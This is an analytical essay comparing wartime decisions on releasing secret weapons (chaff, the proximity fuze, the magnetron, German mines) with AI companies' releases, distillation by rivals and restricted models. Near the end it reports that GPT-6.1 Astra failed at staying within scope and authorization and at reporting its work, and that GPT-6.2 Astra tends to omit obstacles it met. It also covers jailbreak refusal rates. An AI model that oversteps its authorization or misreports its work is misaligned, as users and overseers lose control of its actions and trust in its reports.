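### Two rules for release

A device like chaff is not used once and then put away. After the first raid, bombers can drop it every night, so a commander mostly has to decide whether to start this month or next. Let g be what his side gains from a month's use, h the harm from a month of enemy use, and C the copying time. Waiting a month gives up g now. It also delays the enemy's copy by a month, which spares his side h, but only if the war is still going on when the copy would have arrived. If q is the chance that the war lasts longer than C, he should start now when:

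g > qh

Two rules follow from this:

1. Use the weapon at once if the gain exceeds the harm from a copy (g > h), however long the war may last.
2. If the harm is greater, hold the weapon until the copying time exceeds the time the war has left. At that point q falls to zero and any gain is enough.

The month of gain comes now and the month of harm comes C later, so a side whose enemy is weakening has more reason to begin using the weapon.

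The rules assume that each month's use brings the same benefit, that copying takes equally long whenever it starts, and that the enemy would not have used the device first. Chaff did not meet the first assumption, because it worked best in its first ten days. Waiting postponed the benefit of surprise without losing it, so the rules overstate the harm of a short delay.

### Chaff in April 1942 and April 1943

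To find how large a German bomber force would have justified waiting, take Portal's assumptions that chaff would prevent 34 per cent of British losses and 62 per cent of German ones. Assume also that both sides lose the same share of the aircraft they send, and that both keep up the same effort over the following months. The weight w is again the number of British bombers that count as much as one German bomber. Waiting is justified if:

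German sorties > British sorties × (0.34 / 0.62) / w

In the spring of 1943 Bomber Command averaged about 140 sorties a night. With w = 1, waiting would have been justified only if the Germans flew about 77 every night. The Air Ministry assumed that the Germans could send six or seven times as many aircraft in a single maximum effort as they could sustain, so 77 a night implies a force of roughly 500.

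The same formula gives the weight w at which the choice was evenly balanced:

| Date and source | British sorties a night | German sorties a night | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1942, raids on Lübeck and Bath | 234 | 125 | 1.0 |
| Air Ministry estimate, March 1943 | 140 | 30–40 | 1.9–2.6 |
| Air Ministry estimate, June 1943 | 140 | 15–25 | 3.1–5.1 |
| Implied by German losses, April–July 1943 | 140 | About 5 | 14 |

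The figure of five sorties a night is based on the 26 German bombers shot down in about 105 nights. If the Germans were losing 4.7 per cent of their sorties, they had flown about 550 in that time.

In April 1942, anyone who feared a German bomber even slightly more than he valued a British one had reason to hold back chaff, but the time the Germans needed to copy it weakens that case. German chaff would not have arrived until July, after the thousand-bomber raids had begun. The British lost 41 aircraft in the Cologne raid alone, and chaff might have saved 14 of them. On Portal's assumption, it would have saved the Germans about 16 aircraft in all their raids on Birmingham and Hull at the end of July. In April, though, Bomber Command's leaders could hardly have relied on a raid that Harris had not yet organised.

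Whether the delay was justified in April 1943 depends on which German force the British had in mind. If the Luftwaffe could have sustained 40 aircraft a night, counting each German bomber as two British ones was enough to justify waiting. This makes the April delay easier to defend than a simple comparison of the two bomber forces suggests, but the defence depends on what the Germans might have done, and they were flying only about five aircraft a night. By June, each German bomber had to count as at least three British ones to justify waiting, even if the Air Ministry's highest estimate was right.

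Errors in the other assumptions could raise or lower the answer. If the Germans were losing 8 per cent of their sorties, chaff could have saved more of their aircraft, and 45 sorties a night would have justified waiting. If chaff prevented only 13 per cent of British losses, which is closer to what happened after July, the figure falls to 30. But chaff also seems to have saved fewer German bombers than Portal expected. If he overestimated both effects by the same factor, the answer is still 77.

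The size of the German force at a given date could also be misleading. In January 1944 Peltz assembled 524 aircraft for his raids on London, about as many as the calculation requires. He could not keep them flying at the necessary rate, but the Air Ministry could not be sure in 1943 that such a force would weaken so quickly.

Copying time could not have settled the matter in either year, since nobody expected the war to end within eleven weeks.

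The invasion of Sicily needs a separate calculation because German chaff there would have harmed the landings. Waiting from 1 May to 24 July to use chaff may have lost 200 bombers and 1,400 men, and it delayed German chaff from about 15 July to 7 October. If a failed landing would have lost 20,000 men, the delay was justified if German chaff would have raised the chance of failure by at least seven percentage points. If Allied chaff had saved only 13 per cent of the bombers being lost, the necessary increase falls to about three points. Even that may be too much to expect, since the Germans would have copied chaff five days after the landings.

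### The fuze in 1943 and December 1944

In the model's terms, the fuze had low stealth on land but high stealth over deep water, so the Navy could use it against ordinary air attacks without waiting for a decisive battle.

If the US Army's 126,000 fuzes had all gone to howitzers between September and December 1943, and each had been as useful as in the earlier estimate for Normandy, they would have saved perhaps 70 to 190 soldiers a month. If German factories could later have made 50,000 copies a month, the Allies would have lost about 420 airmen a month to them, assuming one extra aircraft lost for every 1,200 fuzes and ten men to an aircraft. The war was very likely to last longer than the Germans would need to copy the fuze, even if that took a year, so both rules favoured holding it back on land.

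A year later, far more fuzes were available. The same assumptions give a saving of about 230 to 630 soldiers a month if the Army had used 105,000 a month. At the lower figure, release was right if:

q < 230 / 420 ≈ 0.55

At the lower figure, the commanders should have kept the fuze off the battlefield only if they thought the war was more likely than not to outlast the copying time. At the higher figure, they should have released it regardless. If bombers in large formations had been three times as vulnerable, release at the lower figure would have been justified only if q was below about 0.18. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the soldiers, since many of the 420 airmen would have survived as prisoners.

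By the second rule, the release should have come in early November 1944 if copying took six months, or in early May 1944 if it took a year. Working out either date required knowing when the war would end.

The Ardennes offensive affected both sides of the inequality. It made each shell more valuable, but it also suggested that Germany might fight on for longer than the Allies had hoped, which would give the enemy more time to copy the fuze. The attack was therefore a weaker argument for releasing the fuze than it seemed in the emergency. If Germany could pass the design to Japan, the Allies had to compare the copying time with the longer of the two wars.

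### The magnetron over Germany

The cavity magnetron, a valve that produced powerful radio waves at wavelengths of about ten centimetres, was so sturdy that it would probably survive an aircraft crash. British officials therefore ruled that H2S, the radar that showed bomber crews the ground below, must use a klystron, a different valve whose principles they believed the Germans knew. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the klystron was too weak, and by August 1942 the physicist Bernard Lovell had persuaded the officials to redesign H2S around the magnetron.

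The timing models leave out the option of substituting a part the enemy already knows. Such a substitute would have let Britain use H2S without exposing its best radar technology, but it did not work well enough.

Lovell recalled in *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron* that the Americans objected in the autumn of 1942 when they learned of the plan. He dated the final permission to the Soviet victory at Stalingrad at the end of January 1943. Bomber Command first used H2S on 30 January. Noel, a contributor to a mailing list on old computers, writes that a bomber carrying it came down near Rotterdam on 2 February, during the second raid with the new radar.

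Stealth was therefore close to zero. According to Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, the Germans reacted unusually fast. Within two weeks of the discovery they had set up a committee with wide powers, which first met on 22 February.

The Germans quickly recognised what the magnetron was but were slow to copy it. When they replaced their night fighters' Lichtenstein radar that autumn, the new set worked at a wavelength of 3.3 metres. The damage came from a countermeasure, the Naxos receiver, which tracked H2S at Kassel 37 weeks after the crash. By then H2S had guided the raids on Hamburg, which lay beyond the range of Oboe. Because H2S brought an early gain and the Germans took a long time to copy the magnetron, the rules support the decision to fly it, at least in hindsight.

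Using the magnetron first could also have made chaff less effective. A ten-centimetre radar is less affected by foil than Lichtenstein was, so by exposing the magnetron in February the British gave German engineers a possible remedy for the foil they would meet in July. Calculating g and h for one secret at a time misses such connections. If the Germans had copied the magnetron faster, it might have been best to use chaff first.

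### Two German mines

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field. Germany began laying these mines almost as soon as the war started, and had little reason to fear that Britain would copy them. Britain had brought its own version into service in 1939, according to Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines*, but Germany had more mines in stock and could lay them from the air. Britain, an island that depended on imports, also had more to lose if both sides used them. By the first rule, Germany should have used the mine at once.

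The real risk for Germany in using magnetic mines was that Britain would develop a countermeasure. Vernon Link, a site on naval mine warfare, notes that magnetic mines had already been used in 1918, and that the British knew they needed the mines' magnetic settings to build an effective defence. They could get these from one intact mine. Dropping mines from aircraft made it more likely that they would find one, because a mine could land on shore by mistake. Germany could have kept the secret longer by laying mines only from ships and submarines, much as the Allies at first used the proximity fuze only at sea, but it would have reached fewer harbours.

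Germany held back the pressure mine, which responds to the change in water pressure under a passing ship, until 1944. It could hardly have saved the mine for a more important occasion than the Allied landings in Normandy. But Roskill's *War at Sea 1939-1945* describes German boats laying mines off the invasion coast on the night after the landings, when more than 132,000 men were already ashore. That night they also mined waters far to the east, where the Germans still expected another invasion.

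Ships had almost no way to sweep pressure mines. The Allies soon recovered one that had fallen on land, and the Admiralty ordered ships to move slowly, which made them less likely to set the mines off. The supply of the armies continued, but in the American sector around Utah beach, four destroyers and two minesweepers sank in ten days, mostly because of mines. Roskill does not separate the pressure mines from older types.

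Axelrod and Iliev assume that the owner of a resource knows the stakes when he has to decide. The Germans did not recognise the decisive day until it was over. They were also less able to use the mine by then, because Allied ships and aircraft quickly drove off or destroyed most of the boats that could lay it. Waiting therefore hurt the German navy, whereas Bomber Command had gained something by it because its fleet was growing.

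### Objections to the calculation

Adding up g and h assumes that one person cares about both. Bomber Command and Fighter Command could each calculate correctly from their own losses and reach opposite conclusions about chaff, and soldiers and airmen could do the same with the fuze. Nobody argued for chaff at Portal's meeting in November 1942, but a calculation would at least have required somebody to supply the missing number.

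Uncertainty about the enemy is harder to reduce. In 1943 the British could have estimated the German effort at anywhere from five to forty sorties a night. Axelrod and Iliev admit that their quantities are hard to estimate, even for software, where researchers can count how often two people find the same flaw. A break-even figure is useful here because a commander who is sure that Germany has far fewer than 500 bombers does not need to know exactly how many it has.

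Choosing the weight w involves a moral judgement. A Lancaster carried seven men, so setting w at three treats one German bomber that escapes as equal to 21 British airmen. If that bomber flew another twenty raids, it would have to kill about one person on each to do as much harm. That is possible, since the first raid on Hamburg killed nearly two people for every bomber sent, though German bombing was much less accurate by then. Even if the numbers came out equal, they would not settle the matter. Morrison could have argued that airmen accept risks that families in London do not, and Harris could have replied that his crews had not agreed to die for lack of a device already in the stores.

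Axelrod also assumed that using the resource does not affect the stakes. But Bomber Command could raise the stakes itself by choosing when to attack, as it did by returning to Hamburg. A commander with that control has less reason to wait for high stakes to arise by chance, and he can set a date to start using the weapon and prepare for it.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions, a problem field gunners had with the proximity fuze in December 1944.

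### Showing a weapon to deter an enemy

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) consider an alternative to using a secret weapon or hiding it, which is to reveal it in peacetime to deter a rival from starting a war. A weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but if its power depends on a weakness the rival can repair, revealing it may make it useless.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they have other ways of doing the same job and when the rival would struggle to counter it. In the journal's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long explains that a unique capability should stay hidden if a rival could easily counter it. He expects states in a major war to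 use what they have. In a crisis, revealing a weapon may help for only a couple of years unless the political gain is permanent, because the rival can fix the weakness afterward.

The main example is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had few other sources of warning and expected the Soviets to find a remedy if they learned of it. A spy ring led by John Walker then betrayed the secret. The Soviets built missiles with longer range and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered much of the ability and talked about it openly, because they believed the Soviets could not build quiet enough submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

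A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked while feeding them false technical information. An American intelligence assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a working Soviet counter. Holmes also recommends revealing the capability and hiding the technical data. That would have been possible with the proximity fuze, because the hard part was manufacturing it, though a public boast might have led the Germans to look for its radio signal. It would not have worked with chaff, because anyone who learned that foil could blind a radar knew nearly everything needed to copy it.

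Green and Long's two questions are about losing the advantage to a countermeasure. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, discusses the spread of the technology, which was the greater danger with chaff.

Deterrence might still have been useful in the dispute over foil. Britain and Germany each had reason to fear the other's retaliation, but each hid its ability to retaliate. If Britain had wanted the restraint to last in 1942, it could have let the Germans learn that its bombers had foil ready and would drop it if German bombers did. The threat would have revealed little, because German engineers already understood the principle, but it would have given them a reason to speed up work on a defence. By 1943 Britain no longer benefited from mutual restraint, and a warning would only have spoiled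 the surprise at Hamburg.

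## What releasing an AI model reveals to rivals

A company that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives its rivals something to study, as Bomber Command did when it dropped foil. A language model is a program that can answer questions and write computer code. It contains billions of numbers called weights. Computers set these during training, mainly by making the program predict the next word in a vast collection of text and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

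Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and engineers who can keep them working together for weeks, much as making the proximity fuze took tube factories, test ranges and inspectors. A rival that already has the chips and engineers may need only an idea to catch up, while one without them can understand the idea and still be unable to use it.

### Proof that an approach works

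On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI published graphs showing that o1 got better at mathematics with more training and with more time to reason. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes its successful methods more likely, but it didn't explain how to reproduce the training. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full version.

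After o1's release, rivals knew which approach to invest in. If exactly one of five equally promising approaches works, a laboratory that tries them one at a time will find it on the third attempt on average. Learning the right approach from a competitor therefore saves an average of two failed projects, though the laboratory still has to carry out the successful one. A captured American fuze would have spared German engineers failed attempts in the same way. As proof that something was possible, o1 was therefore more like the fuze than like chaff.

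Hiding the reasoning was a form of restricted use. OpenAI sold the answers but withheld the full chains of reasoning, which were the easiest part to copy because a rival could use them as worked examples to train its own model.

### What DeepSeek discovered for itself

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1, on 20 January 2025. That was 130 days after the o1 preview. By comparison, the first German foil raid came 75 days after the first British one.

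DeepSeek's paper on R1 is good evidence that the company worked out much of the method itself. In its main experiment, DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward r, for instance 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage A:

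A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Repeating this process raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The paper gives 74.4 per cent for an early version of o1.

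This step required an answer key but not OpenAI's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning technique in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach on the day R1 came out. As with chaff, several groups seem to have reached the idea at about the same time.

The discovery was not wholly independent. In its paper, DeepSeek credited o1 with being the first model to improve by reasoning for longer. When *Nature* published a revised version in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its original training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not included them deliberately. DeepSeek probably learned from o1 that the approach was worth pursuing on a large scale, and then worked out most of the method itself.

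Some American accounts give copying a larger role. In written testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood said DeepSeek created R1 through an attack that extracted another company's outputs. Just Security argues more cautiously that engineering alone does not explain the efficiency of Chinese models. Neither claim accounts for the experiment with the answer key, which other researchers could repeat because DeepSeek had published it.

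The reasoning step was also cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. The new step therefore accounted for:

294,000 / 6,294,000 ≈ 5 per cent

Those sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases. But they suggest that a company with a strong model could add reasoning almost as easily as an air force could cut foil, while a company without one still had most of the work to do.

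### Published methods and downloadable weights

DeepSeek revealed far more than OpenAI had. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, said the company had "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing. As with foil, anyone can try a published method on a small scale at once. But reproducing R1 itself required a starting model of similar quality, so most people who read the paper could not do it.

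R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it, and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025. Neither wartime device closely matches this. German gunners could have fired a captured fuze only once, but anyone can copy a model's weights without limit and use them without training anything.

A rival who downloads a released model still needs chips to run it. R1 has 671 billion weights, and at one byte each they fill 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The file also doesn't include the training data or a record of how the developers chose it. Having the model, like having a finished fuze, is not enough to build the next one, although the rival can modify the model and train others on its answers.

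Restricting access to the weights does not always work. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A thief could also steal and post weights that a developer never meant to share, much as Julius Rosenberg stole a proximity fuze.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends questions to the teacher, stores the answers and adjusts the student until it is likely to give the same ones. If the student assigns probability p to the next word of a stored answer, its error is −log p, which is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

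Every customer receives a model's outputs, so a rival can collect them almost as easily as a German farmer could pick up foil. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a paper from November 2024, two months after o1's release. Although o1's full reasoning was hidden, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University could still use its answers. They selected about 5,000 of them, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

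DeepSeek's paper shows that copying a stronger model worked much better for a smaller Alibaba model than repeating the discovery. The smaller model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, but 72.6 per cent after training on R1's outputs instead.

However, both versions began with a capable model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, says that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation resembles chaff for companies that have already trained strong models, but it is closer to the fuze for everyone else, because a model's answers alone are of little use to them.

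### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI warned the House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). According to The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised where their requests came from.

Eleven days later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its own complaint, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

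The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, are much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
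| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure, though some of the increase may come from better detection. It overlaps with an earlier count for Alibaba: Lawfare reports that Anthropic had told lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a rival gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. But the Shanghai project used only about 5,000 answers, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been valuable. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

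In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. It is unclear why the agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The list may refer to later versions of the two models, but then it doesn't explain the original R1.

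The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which mentions only one distillation case involving its most advanced families of models. In that case, Zhipu tried to distill Fable but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered.

### How the accused replied

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry answered the American agencies on the companies' behalf. It called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice", and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back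 at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

In an interview for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), AI researcher Tian Feng called Anthropic's distillation charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying records of Claude conversations.

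The charge of double standards in the dispute that Fortune (2026) covers has some force, because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. That parallel is weaker, because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight and nobody needs a false account to use it.

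Distillation is not in itself illegal, and Anthropic objects mainly to fraud and to companies getting around its ban on access from China. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic traced the accounts, and it has reasons to make the problem look serious, because it competes with these companies and supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. But the accused have offered no specific rebuttal, and the traffic was probably real. It is much less certain how far that traffic explains the quality of Chinese models.

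American companies can make distillation harder but not end it. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning and asks some users to prove their identity. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but altered answers could harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake. Blocking rivals' accounts is not enough, because rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations.

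### What a four-month lag measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. In July the British government's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks, such as finding flaws in software, at four to seven months. Both estimates fall between the eleven weeks Germany took to answer British foil and the year or more it would probably have needed to copy the fuze.

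Neither figure is a copying time, because rivals were already working on similar models. The effect of exposure is the difference between two lags:

time saved by exposure = lag without exposure − lag with exposure

If rivals trail the leader by four months, observers can measure that lag but not how long it would have been without any access to the leader's work. That access saved the rivals five months if they would otherwise have been nine months behind, but only one if they would have been five months behind.

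Measuring the lag by release dates adds another error. Suppose the leader tests a finished model privately for three months and the follower for one. If the measured lag is four months, the follower's model was ready six months after the leader's. A shortage of chips can also lengthen the lag, even when the follower knows every method. Distillation is good at passing on selected skills, so a student model may equal its teacher on a test while remaining worse at other work.

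A rival can start copying a new AI model soon after its release. While MiniMax was copying Claude, Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Turning the model's answers into a finished product takes much longer.

Models that a company keeps from the public offer a better test of whether rivals need distillation to catch up. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not generally available. If Chinese models match these two as quickly as they matched publicly available models, direct distillation cannot have been essential. A much longer delay would support the American agencies' view, although a chip shortage could also cause such a delay.

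Forecasts differ on how much copying can help a follower. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. The Shanghai researchers similarly worried that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A model that only imitates another has little left to learn once the two are equally good. But Bessent's "never" goes too far, because DeepSeek improved its model by checking answers, which doesn't require another model to imitate.

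### How long an idea stays inside one company

Staff who change jobs can carry both kinds of secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code. An engineer could remember one and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon, so such a secret is like foil. Knowledge of how to run a large training system is more like fuze production. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Those files could help a rival build its own chips and data centres, the equivalent of the fuze factory. Production takes time to copy even with help from experienced people, as the British found with their naval fuze.

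Very little is known about how long a company keeps an unpublished idea about a model's architecture (the design of its network) to itself. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it refused to describe the architecture, partly because of competition. By that summer, analysts were reporting that GPT-4 used a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports were right, OpenAI's decision to use this design stayed secret for about four months after release. Google researchers had already published the general design in 2017.

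Google DeepMind's precautions suggest a somewhat longer period. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's British employees could not join a competitor for up to a year after leaving. The company presumably thought its secrets would keep some value for that long, though this is only a guess about how long they last.

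The known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Outsiders learn about an idea when it leaks or when somebody else publishes it, while ideas that are still secret leave no date to count. Independent discovery works in the opposite direction, and its effect depends on how many rivals are looking. If discoveries come at random and each of five rivals would need five years on average to find an idea, the first of them will find it after:

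5 years / 5 rivals = 1 year

A particular rival would still need five years on average, unless the first rival to succeed published its method. DeepSeek published its method with R1, and after that OpenAI gained much less protection from keeping quiet about o1.

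## Delayed and restricted AI releases compared with the wartime decisions

Keeping an AI model off the market can make it harder to copy, but companies have seldom given that as their main reason for holding one back. More often they have feared what customers would do with the model, or what it would do on its own. A company that fears copying has to keep rivals away from the model, but if it fears criminal use, it may gain by giving a rival's security staff access.

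### Why companies held models back

| Decision | Main stated reasons | What the company allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Misuse | Smaller versions for anyone; the full model after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Misuse | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Misuse, copying and limited capacity | Public use, with an older model answering risky requests |
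| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Misuse and the model's own actions | Public use, with full cyber features for a few testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unreliability | No public release |

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a passage of text convincingly. OpenAI's announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, warned that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI first published a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights, then two larger versions, and finally the full model in November. But it had described its method, and by August two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published a model as large as the full GPT-2 for about $50,000 of computing. The delay could therefore keep such a model from the public for only about six months. OpenAI said in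 November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay had helped or that there had been little danger.

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious software flaws the model had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers found them. One of the partners was Google, which makes competing models, and this suggests that imitation was not Anthropic's main fear.

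Some people suspected that the real reason for the restriction was a shortage of computing capacity. The Information reported on an unpublished blog post, accidentally made public, in which Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to run and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient" before any general release. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, notes that Anthropic attributed the restriction purely to safety. That is hard to accept, because the draft suggests that cost alone would have delayed a general release. But a capacity shortage does not explain whom Anthropic chose to give access. It could have sold access to the highest bidders, but it offered defenders and others in the programme up to $100 million of free use.

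Nine weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives separate reasons for three restrictions. When customers ask about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead because of the risk of misuse. Opus 4.8 also takes over when a customer seems to be distilling Fable, because a rival might release the copy without safeguards. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra charge only until 22 June, because Anthropic was unsure it could meet demand. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable gave worse answers to questions about building advanced AI.

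The reason for the rule against distillation is the closest to the reason for withholding chaff. But Fighter Command feared what the Germans themselves would do with foil, whereas Anthropic says it fears that someone who copied a model would let anyone use the copy.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI feared that a criminal might use this ability or that the model might attack something without permission. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version will review code and write repairs but refuses to write programs that demonstrate an attack. At first, only a small group of testers received the full cyber features.

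Later that month OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Secrecy does not fix such faults, so the nearest wartime parallel is the wrongly sized foil strips that factories had to correct before bombers could use them.

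GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November, seven weeks later. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports from OpenAI's safety document that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it met when it describes its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, so OpenAI had evidently not removed that fault in the extra weeks.

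The US government imposed some restrictions itself. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching them, because of an export-control order. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, with officials "approving access customer by customer". This government control was closer to wartime practice, in which the Combined Chiefs decided where gunners could fire the fuze.

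### Choosing whom to trust

The over-water rule let any warship with the right guns use the proximity fuze, because duds sank where the enemy could not recover them. An AI company cannot rely on geography in this way, because customers send requests over the internet to a model running in data centres. The company has to decide which customers to trust.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to users it had chosen, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly. According to Tech Brew (2026), they had access before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. Anthropic was investigating whether they had got in through an outside supplier's systems.

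The risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each of n organisations has an independent chance p of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200, which is roughly the number after the expansion that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes.

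An intruder with an account still has less than a German engineer with a complete fuze would have had, because the model's weights stay in the data centre and the company can close the account. However, the intruder keeps any answers he has saved, and he can exploit any software flaws he has found until somebody repairs them.

Customers can also try to trick the public version into doing forbidden work, which is called jailbreaking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

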